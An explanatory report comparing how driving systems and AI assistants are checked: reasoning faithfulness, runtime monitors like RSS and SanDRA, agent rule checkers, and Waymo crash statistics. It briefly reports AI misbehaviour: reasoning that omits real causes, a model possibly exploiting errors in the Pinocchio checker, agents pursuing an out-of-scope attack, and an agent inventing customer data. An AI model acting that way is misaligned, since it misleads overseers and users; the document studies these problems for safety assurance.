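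KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2 November 2026) describes a camera-only model that drives without writing anything. It has 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Alpamayo 1, and trained for under a day on eight graphics processors. It used about 1,800 hours of public driving data, whereas Alpamayo 1 had 80,000 hours. KE:SAI reports that its model outperformed both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator.

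The developers also tried to prevent the shortcut Song and colleagues had described. They first trained the network without the car's speed or points along its route, so that it had to learn from the images. They added the speed in a second stage and the route points in a third, but left the route points out of three-quarters of the examples in that third stage.

The developers ran this comparison themselves, and their training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim scenes. The models also differ in many ways besides their use of language. The result suggests that written reasoning isn't necessary for this level of driving, but it doesn't show how removing it would affect Alpamayo.

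### Reasoning in the same terms as the trajectory

One proposed fix is to stop reasoning in ordinary language. Tang and colleagues note that a rubbish bin and a stalled car are very different in language, although a driver has to avoid both. Tan and colleagues' model, LCDrive, instead uses a vocabulary of 1,024 small changes of position and heading, each lasting a tenth of a second, for both its reasoning and its final trajectory.

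LCDrive proposes one second of movement, predicts where nearby road users would then be, and continues from there until it has covered five seconds. It does this for two possible plans before producing the trajectory. Its average error was 1.63 metres, compared with 1.65 for the text-reasoning model, and its collision rate was also slightly lower. But it left the drivable area within five seconds more often, in 3.3% of clips rather than 3.0%.

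Tan and colleagues' results contradict their claim of a lower error than text reasoning in every type of scenario. The text-reasoning model had the lower error in nine of fifteen types, including scenes with pedestrians and cyclists, though its extra training data may explain some of this advantage.

An assessor could plot LCDrive's proposed movements on a map, which is more precise than reading "go left". The predictions about other road users are harder to inspect, because the model stores them as numbers that people can't easily interpret. The final trajectory doesn't have to match either proposal, although their shared vocabulary makes a mismatch easier to measure.

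### Reasoning that the planner must execute

The Chinese carmaker XPeng makes the reasoning much shorter but keeps it readable. In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), its model chooses two to six codes from a fixed list, such as "prepare for a right turn", "decelerate" and "yield to a hazard". In lane-change scenes, the average sideways error was 0.31 metres, compared with 0.36 for a version that wrote ordinary text and 0.59 for one without reasoning. XPeng estimates that producing the codes takes at most 66 milliseconds, while a long written explanation can take about 300.

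Because the list of codes is fixed, engineers can examine every one before release, as they can with the manoeuvres of a classical planner. XPeng calls the codes executable, but the part of the network that generates the trajectory also receives information from the images, so it could ignore the codes. The company reports no test in which it changed the codes and measured whether the car's trajectory changed to match. Its planning results are also open-loop.

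Other researchers reward consistency during training. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) uses rules to compare the reasoning with the chosen manoeuvre. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies between the scene, the reasoning and the action, and used its score as a reward. They report that faithfulness improved by 4% over existing methods that train for agreement and by 18% over training on trajectory error alone. Their planner also responded 1.6 times as much as a leading model to rare, artificially altered scenes.

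Rewarding a model for passing the Pinocchio check can improve its explanations, but it also makes the check less useful as evidence, because the model may pass partly by exploiting Pinocchio's errors. An assessor would need a different test, preferably one that changes the reasoning.

Wagner and colleagues' motion model enforces the connection between text and behavior most directly, because it computes the car's trajectory from the stated actions alone. After this change, at least 88% of individual actions agreed with the text for every model. The assessor can then concentrate on whether the stated actions are safe.

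Alpamayo 2 lost detail when its text had full control, and its average score fell from 5.06 to 4.69. Even the expert's own path, translated into this list of actions and back into movement, scored only 5.93 out of 10. "Decelerate and steer slightly left" leaves out much of what a car needs to pass a row of cones. Engineers could add more detailed actions, but the design would then look increasingly like the classical hierarchy that end-to-end models replaced.

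### What assistants leave out of their reasoning

Tests of assistants usually change something in the input and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Suppose an assistant booking a dentist appointment picks Tuesday, but picks Thursday when the clinic's website labels that appointment "recommended". The label influenced the choice, so reasoning that mentions only the user's calendar leaves out a cause.

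Yanda Chen and colleagues published tests of this general kind in 2025 in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Foutter and colleagues report that other studies have also found unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings. However, an omission doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false, and Manalu and colleagues caution against judging faithfulness by a single measure. OpenAI has stated that monitorability, or how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, fell in GPT-6 Astra.

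Written reasoning can still reveal information that is missing from the action log. The commands alone would not have shown that many agents in the Hugging Face attack knew the attack was out of scope, or that Astra sometimes suspected a reply was automated before treating it as permission.

An assistant may also depend on its text more than a car does. Alpamayo can choose a trajectory from the images without writing anything. When an assistant hands a long task to a fresh copy through a written summary, the new copy starts with only what the summary contains, so its next action depends on *c* without direct access to all of *x*. The text must then influence what happens, though it may still omit the reason for an earlier decision.

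### Using stated reasoning as evidence

Text that reveals a problem is usually stronger evidence than text that looks harmless. Suppose an assistant has an improper reason for 10% of its actions, and its reasoning reveals this in 30% of those cases without ever raising a false alarm. If the reasoning reveals an improper motive, the assessor has found a problem. If it doesn't, the chance of an improper reason falls only to

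0.10 × 0.70 / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7.2%

The 30% figure is invented, and the real one is hard to measure. Researchers can count how often a model mentions a label they placed on a website, but they can't plant every influence the model might encounter in use.

An assessor can also test whether the written reasoning explains the behavior. If a car brakes sharply and its model has written "slow down for the cyclist", engineers can remove the cyclist from the recording and run the model again. If the model still brakes, they need another explanation. This test requires access to the model. It also requires many runs, because one altered scene doesn't establish a general rule.

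The results apply only to the model tested. Alpamayo 1.5 responded differently from Alpamayo-R1 even though they share an architecture, and a carmaker that distils either one into a smaller model for its cars would have to repeat the edits on that smaller model.

For the left turn, an assessor still has to test whether the trajectory yields to oncoming cars at different speeds and distances. The written reasoning can help the assessor choose which cases to test first. If the model often writes "the road is clear" when a motorcycle is approaching, engineers should investigate how the system handles motorcycles, even if the car has stopped for every motorcycle so far.

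## Can an unsafe step be stopped while the system is running?

Software can check a car's planned trajectory before the car follows it, even if the model's written reasoning doesn't explain that trajectory. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks proposed or executed steps during operation. It needs a rule for recognising unsafe steps, enough information to apply that rule, and a safe alternative, but it doesn't need an explanation of why the planner chose a step.

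### A simple checker and a fallback

Usually, a complex planner proposes each step and a much simpler monitor accepts or rejects it. If the monitor rejects a step, a fallback takes over, such as a program that brakes the car within its lane. The planner may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, but engineers can keep the monitor and fallback small enough to test thoroughly, or even prove correct, and base most of the safety argument on those two parts.

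The monitor has to intervene while the fallback can still work, because braking would come too late once a collision was certain. It should therefore accept a step only if the fallback could still keep the car safe afterwards. If it rejects a step, the fallback takes over immediately. As long as the fallback can keep the car safe at the start, the car stays safe whatever the planner proposes, because every step either preserves that ability or is replaced by the fallback. The argument fails if the monitor's assessment of the situation is wrong or the fallback doesn't work as engineers assumed.

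Waymo's AI-based validation layer has a similar position in the car, but it is harder to verify than the simple monitor in this argument.

### Calculating a safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed driving rules that a monitor can apply. They work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its simplest rule gives the minimum distance *d* between a car and the one ahead:

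*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*

Here *v*₁ is the following car's speed and *v*₂ is the front car's speed. The following car may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time *ρ*, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *B*. The first three terms sum to the following car's worst-case stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, *d* is zero.

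Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values of 0.3 seconds for *ρ*, 2 m/s² for *a*, 4 m/s² for *b* and 8 m/s² for *B*. With both cars at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the distance in metres is

4.2 + 0.1 + 26.2 − 12.1 = 18.4

At 100 km/h, the distance is about 61 metres. At 50 km/h, it would rise to about 34 metres if the response time were one second instead of 0.3.

When the gap falls below *d*, the following car must start braking within 0.3 seconds and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that it won't hit the front car relies on the front car braking harder. Once the two cars are moving at the same speed, the front car slows down faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is smallest either at the beginning or at the end, and the formula leaves enough room in both cases.

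Hasuo points out that such a rule reduces future safety to a condition that software can check from current positions and speeds. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the rule, using differential equations to model the cars' motion, and did the same for cars driving towards each other.

A car can also apply the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit. This works because the rules never require opposite actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that if a car also had to speed up whenever another approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

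The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a car that follows at exactly 18.4 metres and does no more than the rule requires could hit it at about 16 km/h. Engineers could assume stronger braking, but the required gap would grow. If they assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the gap at 50 km/h would be 30.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a car would then have to treat all moving traffic ahead as stationary, which would prevent a normal flow. They want regulators to choose the values. RSS aims only to keep a car from causing a crash. They don't promise that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others can't stop them from driving into it.

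### SanDRA: checking a language model's driving decisions

RSS can reject a following distance, but a planner may also propose a lane change or a stop. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes a system that checks such decisions when a language model makes them.

SanDRA first turns the traffic scene into text, including the lanes, the car's speed and the positions of other vehicles. The language model then returns a ranked list of up to three options. Each option combines a speed action (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, left or right), so there are at most 12 combinations.

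Software then translates each option into temporal logic. "Accelerate and stay in lane" becomes

G(acceleration > 0.2 m/s²) ∧ G(in current lane)

where G means "at every moment in the period under review" and ∧ means "and". "Move to the right lane" becomes FG(in right lane), which means that from some moment on the car is in that lane. SanDRA can add formulas for three German traffic rules: keep a safe distance, don't brake abruptly without a reason, and obey the speed limit.

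Reachability analysis then calculates every state the car could reach at each moment while satisfying the formulas and avoiding the space that other vehicles may occupy. If no such state exists at some moment, SanDRA rejects the option and tries the next one. Otherwise, it accepts the option and can pass the states to a trajectory planner as limits. If every option fails, or the language model answers too late, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

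If SanDRA accepts a decision, the car should have at least one safe way to carry it out, though other ways may be unsafe. Acceptance doesn't strictly prove that a safe way exists, because calculating the exact set of safe states is generally infeasible and SanDRA instead uses a slightly larger set that contains it. If the larger set is empty, no safe way exists. Otherwise, the trajectory planner still has to find an actual path.

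In one example, a car approached a junction in a German town at 7.7 m/s, and the user had asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane, and its second was to move right at constant speed. SanDRA rejected both because they led to collisions, and accepted the third, which was to slow down in the current lane. When Lin and colleagues added the traffic rules, no option satisfied both the rule on keeping a safe distance and the rule against braking abruptly, because the car was going too fast. SanDRA therefore chose a fail-safe stop.

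Lin and colleagues compared several versions of SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without a formal check. The ranges in the table cover three levels of simulated motorway traffic. In the "likely movements" versions, the check used only each vehicle's most likely path, while in the "possible movements" versions it allowed for everything the vehicle might do.

| Version | Runs without a collision | Steps with no collision or broken rule, out of 30 | Steps spent in the fallback |
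|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | 8–12 | None |
| SanDRA, likely movements | 73–83% | 11–15 | About 7% |
| SanDRA, likely movements and traffic rules | 97–100% | 20 | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, possible movements | 100% | 13–17 | 4–8% |
| SanDRA, possible movements and traffic rules | 100% | 20–21 | 26–27% |

A check based on poor predictions may not help. In the lightest traffic, SanDRA avoided a collision in 25 of 30 runs when it considered only other vehicles' likely movements, while DiLu avoided one in 28. Considering all possible movements prevented every collision. Adding the traffic rules made the car brake in about a quarter of steps and shortened the distance it covered by roughly 15 to 25%. Much of this braking came at the start, because most runs began with the car too close to the one ahead.

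These results cover only nine minutes of driving for each version, made up of 90 six-second runs from ten random starting points per traffic level. The simulator had no emergency manoeuvre, so the researchers used a stronger form of its ordinary "slower" command instead of a verified fail-safe trajectory.

The check took 0.033 seconds on average, but GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to rank the options. A car at 50 km/h covers 77 metres in that time. The simulation must have paused while the model ran, because the car made five decisions per simulated second. On a real road, GPT-4o would miss almost every deadline, so the car would stay in its fallback. A small model running locally took 0.67 seconds, which is still too slow for five decisions a second.

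### What can the monitor see?

The safe-distance formula is easy to verify, but the monitor also needs the other car's position. If it relies on a neural network to recognise pedestrians, as SMIRK did, it can apply a proven rule correctly but leave out a pedestrian the network failed to detect.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe two approaches to this problem. Under the dependability perspective, developers treat the AI as untrusted and guard it with simpler systems. Under the trustworthiness perspective, they try to make the AI itself reliable through careful training, internal restrictions and testing. Designs can fall anywhere between the two, depending on how much the safety argument relies on the AI behaving well.

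Bloomfield and Rushby favour guarding because a guard can provide strong assurance for the whole system while assuming little about the AI. Testing alone can't justify very high confidence, so engineers also need to understand how a critical component works. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, whose internal workings come from training examples rather than from a design that people can inspect.

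But they concede that in many systems the guard needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings, so designers need some of both approaches. They suggest guards that use different methods from the planner, and several layers of protection. The first guard might use machine learning to perceive, with a simpler system guarding it, and so on until the last layer is conventional engineering. In a car, the last layer might be radar that triggers braking for any large object close ahead. The radar wouldn't have the same blind spots as a camera network, though it couldn't work out right of way at a junction.

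Guarding also requires a definition of what counts as an error. For a car, "closer than 18.4 metres" is enough, but nobody has an equally short definition for an assistant with access to someone's email.

### Checking an assistant before and during its work

The simplest guard for an assistant is the set of permissions a user chooses for each tool. They can block a payment, but they can't express a rule such as "pay only after the user has seen the total". Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies, many of them on ways to specify and check rules for language-model agents.

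One option is to check the whole plan before the agent starts. A program called AgentProof turns an agent's workflow into a graph and searches it for faults. In a test on 18 workflows, it found structural defects in 27%, and 55% failed a rule about human approval. It took less than a second on graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. Checking in advance can prevent harm, but only if the plan already exists. This kind of check could cover the program that Claude Code writes for a dynamic workflow, but not the steps that each helper will choose later.

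The alternative is to check each action just before it happens. AgentSpec lets developers write rules that block, log or redirect an action. According to the survey, it prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and took only milliseconds per rule. Such a monitor can handle plans that change as the agent works, but it can't check steps that the model hasn't chosen yet. When the dentist assistant cancelled the old appointment, the monitor could not have predicted that the Tuesday slot was about to disappear.

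A third system, ProbGuard, is designed to warn of violations further ahead. It learns from earlier runs how likely each situation is to lead to a violation, and warns when the probability gets too high. In driving tests, it warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. Because it needs records of similar runs, it is least useful for a task the agent has never attempted.

### From ordinary language to formal rules

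These checks need precise rules, but users and managers write in ordinary language. Suppose the user says, "Don't leave me without an appointment." A language model might translate this as

G(cancel → F book)

which means that a booking eventually follows every cancellation. The formula is well formed, but it permits the assistant to cancel first and hope for the best. The user probably meant

G(cancel → new appointment already booked)

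A monitor can enforce the second rule by blocking an early cancellation. It can't enforce the first that way, because nobody knows when the assistant cancels whether a booking will follow. The second rule also conflicts with the clinic's limit of one booking per patient, which isn't apparent from the first rule. No plan can satisfy the second rule, so the assistant would have to ask the user what to do.

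Dantas and colleagues report how often such translations go wrong on Planetarium, a benchmark in which models turn descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o's output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%. Newer models may do much better, and planning problems aren't the same as safety rules. But a wrong translation is dangerous because the software can then prove that a plan obeys the wrong rule.

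SanDRA avoids most of this problem because its sub-goals are fixed. Researchers wrote one formula for each of seven driving actions and could check them all by hand. An assistant that sets its own sub-goals would need new formulas while it works.

### Does blocking unsafe actions produce a safe result?

An agent that is blocked from taking an unsafe step still has to find a safe way to finish its task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this in simulated customer service for an airline and an online shop. The agents had to follow rules such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. In one design, a second copy of the same language model checked each proposed action against the rules. If it rejected the action, the agent received the reason and could try again.

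In one airline task, the agent tried to change a flight without checking who the customer was. The checker blocked the change, and the agent apologised and asked for either a passport number or an email address and postcode. It then completed the task safely.

Such results were rare. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed, and the percentage they completed without breaking any rule.

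| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

According to Sah and colleagues, the checker stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule. With the checker, safe completion stayed the same in one of the four cases and rose slightly in the other three. The checker clearly increased the amount of text the models processed, by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8. Dantas and colleagues conclude that blocking individual actions isn't enough for a safe result. In their summary of the evidence, they make the stronger claim that enforcement reduces the rate of safe completion, which these results don't support.

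Sah and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to agents that can't recover after a block, but their data suggests another cause. A later audit found that GPT-OSS-20B had used invented data, such as made-up customer details, in 93.7% of its shop runs across all the designs. Yet with the checker in place, at most 157 of its 345 shop runs included any intervention. The checker must have missed many of the violations that the audit counted, so the 94% figure can't cover all of them. Blocks alone also reduced success only slightly. Runs in which the checker rejected something but no software error occurred succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither.

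To guard against the invented data, Sah and colleagues propose ordinary software that needs no language model. It would reject any customer or order number that hadn't already appeared in the agent's search results. They haven't tested this guard, but, like the safe-distance formula, it is simple enough to verify.

Another remedy is to offer the agent a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one. The survey describes Agent-C, a system that does this while the model is still writing its tool call. With Agent-C, GPT-5's rule compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. These results are much better than those of Sah and colleagues, but the model was also far stronger, so the method may account for only part of the difference.

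In their survey, Dantas and colleagues grade the evidence for nine main claims on a four-level scale. Seven get the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These include the findings on translation, blocking and Agent-C. The blocking finding comes from one study of two small models in a narrow setting. The survey also grades leniently, because it starts each claim at "High" and marks it down, whereas the usual method starts studies without random assignment at "Low".

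### What happens after the system stops?

A monitor also needs a safe state to put the system into. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safe failures, such as a broken-down train that comes to a halt, from unsafe ones. A car's minimal risk condition is meant to be a safe failure. Lin and colleagues give the example of a car that stops on the hard shoulder, where it can remain safely for as long as necessary. If it stopped in the fast lane instead, another driver might hit it. Pulling over can be dangerous too, as the Cruise crash showed.

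Stopping can also cause trouble when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for remote confirmation before they proceed. According to the company, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Although it is sensible for one car to wait for advice at a dark junction, dozens of waiting cars can block a fire engine. Waymo planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

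A chat assistant may have no safe place to stop partway through a task, as a car has on the hard shoulder. Suppose an assistant is moving a shop's 10,000 customer records to a new database, and a monitor stops it after 6,000. Both databases will then be missing some customers. Restoring the old database could recover its missing records, but it could also lose any orders the new one has already taken. Stopping an assistant in the middle of a payment can lead to a double charge, as can happen when a payment page times out.

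Programmers have long had ways to limit such damage. A database can treat a group of changes as one transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. A payment request can carry a unique number that lets the bank recognise a repeat. For the migration, the assistant could copy all the records while the old database stays in use, and switch over only after checking the copy. A monitor could then stop the work at any time before the switch without affecting customers.

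These methods don't help when a step affects someone outside the system. Rolling back a database doesn't unsend an email or make a clinic return a cancelled slot. Like the car's monitor, the assistant's monitor should allow a step only if the system can still stop safely afterwards. For example, it could require the clinic to hold the new slot before the assistant cancels Thursday's dentist appointment. If the clinic can't hold it, the safest time to stop is before the cancellation, while the user still has an appointment.

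## What evidence would justify calling a multistep agent safe?

A monitor that stops an assistant from cancelling an appointment until the clinic has reserved a new one controls only one hazard. To call a whole assistant or car safe, its makers need evidence about all its hazards together, including any they never thought of. The most direct evidence is how often the system harms people in real use. Of the two, only self-driving cars have such a record so far.

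### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a constant rate of *λ* per mile, and one death doesn't make another more likely. The chance of no deaths in *N* miles is then exp(−*λN*). Setting this chance to 5% gives

*λ* = ln(20) / *N* ≈ 3 / *N*

If an agent completes *N* test runs without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 3/*N*, because at any higher rate a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. For example, 100 test runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%.

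Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US traffic caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death over that distance would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

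Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can establish its injury rate with far fewer miles.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. According to the company, they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% below its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. These rates correspond to about 182 injury crashes, compared with an expected 1,023 or so. With about 182 crashes, chance alone could shift Waymo's rate by only about 15% either way. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent than the benchmark, but that result is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58.

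Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. Their figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and according to Clubic, Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

The company produced these figures itself. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published an outside check, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used crash reports that self-driving companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. The companies had to report even minor scrapes, which human drivers seldom do, so the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident.

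They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of 736 incidents. For Waymo's cars without a human driver, this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49. Seven further crashes had no record of whether anyone was hurt. Even if all seven had caused injuries, Waymo's injury crash rate would have been 72% below the human rate.

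Some of the more specific results come from very few crashes. Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes, neither of which injured anyone. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, based on three crashes, with a confidence interval from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about one over that distance, so a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

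### Compared with which human drivers?

The two studies agree that Waymo's cars crash less often, but their human benchmarks differ widely. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's cars, to June 2026 | Waymo's human benchmark | Human rate in the IIHS study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
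| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | Not included |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1.49 |

Waymo adjusts its benchmark in two main ways. It assumes that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, which multiplies the recorded number by about 1.5. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas and made neither adjustment. Correcting their San Francisco rate for unreported injuries would raise it only from 1.27 to about 1.9, so most of the gap between their rate and Waymo's 6.71 must have other causes, such as the choice of streets.

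Waymo's adjustment avoids unfairly comparing a car in a busy city centre with drivers in quiet suburbs, but the size of the resulting reduction depends on the statistical model used. In a harsher comparison, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is still 55% lower than the IIHS's 1.49. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes injuries too slight for a police report.

Other differences affect what the figures mean. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars were empty when they crashed, so they had no passengers to injure. Both comparisons also exclude freeways, and Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. Its count wouldn't include a crash between two other vehicles trying to avoid a Waymo car that had stopped in a bad place.

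Critics also object to using the average driver as the standard, as in Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues themselves write that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a system "safe". IIHS president David Harkey calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

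A stricter standard would be to compare the car with an attentive driver, but the result depends on when the comparison starts. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, whereas an attentive driver, according to the company's model, would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison covers only the response after the child appeared. NHTSA is also investigating how the car should behave near schools at drop-off time, since a careful driver might already have been going more slowly.

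### One injury crash in 2.7 billion planning cycles

Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles equals one injury crash every 1.49 million miles. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that distance takes about 74,600 hours to drive. A planner that runs ten times a second completes about 2.7 billion cycles in that time.

This doesn't mean that the planner makes only one bad decision in 2.7 billion. The car replaces most bad trajectories before they do any harm, and other road users cause many of the crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in another 5.

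Matching this evidence by testing single steps would be hard. To show that fewer than one cycle in 2.7 billion leads to an injury, testers would need about 8 billion cycles without an injury. A person grading one recorded trajectory a second would need about 255 years. A fleet of 4,000 cars, roughly the size of Waymo's, could produce that many cycles in under three days of continuous driving. However, the fleet would expose other people to the risk while collecting the evidence, so a company needs good reasons to expect a low crash rate before it starts.

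### School buses: an average hides a repeated failure

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly failed to stop or drove on too early. According to Waymo, the defect it later identified caused no collisions, so it did not affect the company's injury rate. Media reports prompted the federal investigation described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

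Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus and made it move off. An assume-guarantee contract between the two features might have exposed the problem, but only if its writers had thought to include the case of a stationary bus.

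Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. Blad quotes the company telling a local news station that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If that meant 3,000 a week, the cars received about one citation per 1,750 encounters. That would be a success rate of 99.94%, but the failures had a common cause and could recur whenever a car faced the same situation.

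By 17 November, Waymo had updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars. The 271 million miles are of little use for judging this repair, because only later encounters with stopped school buses are relevant. At the assumed rate, showing with 95% confidence that citations had become rarer would take about 5,250 encounters without a citation, or less than two weeks of operation.

By late January, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, and its spokesperson told Blad that they had continued after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop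 arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the average driver would have been a low standard to match in this case.

The investigators haven't yet determined the cause. But the wrong answer suggests that the same violation could happen in a way the November update might not have prevented, even if the update fully repaired the original defect. Tests of a repair therefore have to cover other ways the hazard could arise as well as the known cause.

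In November 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a recall query to examine whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, but this doesn't show that the update made the cars worse, because the period after that date was much longer than the period before. Waymo says it has received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police can issue a citation only if somebody notices the violation.

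In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA (2026), and the recall over construction zones followed in June. A fleet can have both of these defects, as well as the one involving school buses, and still have a low average injury rate.

### Why assistants have no comparable record

A chat assistant has no obvious equivalent of a mile driven. Its maker could count tasks, hours or tool calls, but a thousand weather searches carry much less risk than a thousand bank transfers. Harm is also harder to notice. A dented car usually leads to a report, but a user may never learn that an assistant opened a passport scan.

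Developers therefore rely heavily on benchmarks. Dantas and colleagues report that no agent scored above 60% for safety on the 2,000-case benchmark where sixteen agents did worse on behaviour than on content. Bensalem and colleagues cite attack success rates of over 84% on another benchmark, which tests resistance to attackers. Many of the models behind such results are now old. Results for newer models can depend greatly on the test, as the conflicting results from OpenAI and AISI for GPT-6 Astra show.

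A large benchmark can also look more precise than it is. With 2,000 cases, the statistical error on a score of 60% is only about two percentage points. That calculation treats the cases as a random sample, but researchers chose them, and nobody knows how closely they resemble what users ask for. Waymo's mileage data avoid this problem, at least for the streets where it operates, because they come from the service itself.

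The mix of tasks can matter as much as the agent. Suppose an assistant causes harm in 0.1% of ordinary tasks and 20% of tasks that are impossible by permitted means. If 1% of requests are impossible, the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.3%

If 5% are impossible, the rate rises to about 1.1%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. A carmaker can limit this uncertainty by restricting its cars to certain streets, but the maker of a general assistant usually lets users type whatever they like.

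Long tasks are slow and expensive to test. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on AISI's simulated network took a median of 15.4 hours. If an agent caused no harm in 12 runs of some task, the upper limit on its true rate of harm, at 95% confidence, would still be 22%. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without harm. At 15.4 hours each, running them one after another would take more than five years. Running them in parallel would save time but would not reduce the computing cost.

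By then the model would be out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. Evidence about one version applies to the next only if there is good reason to think the relevant behaviour hasn't got worse. Cars have this problem too, since a single change to Waymo's prediction software introduced the school-bus defect. But an assistant can also change without a new model, for instance when a user connects it to a bank account.

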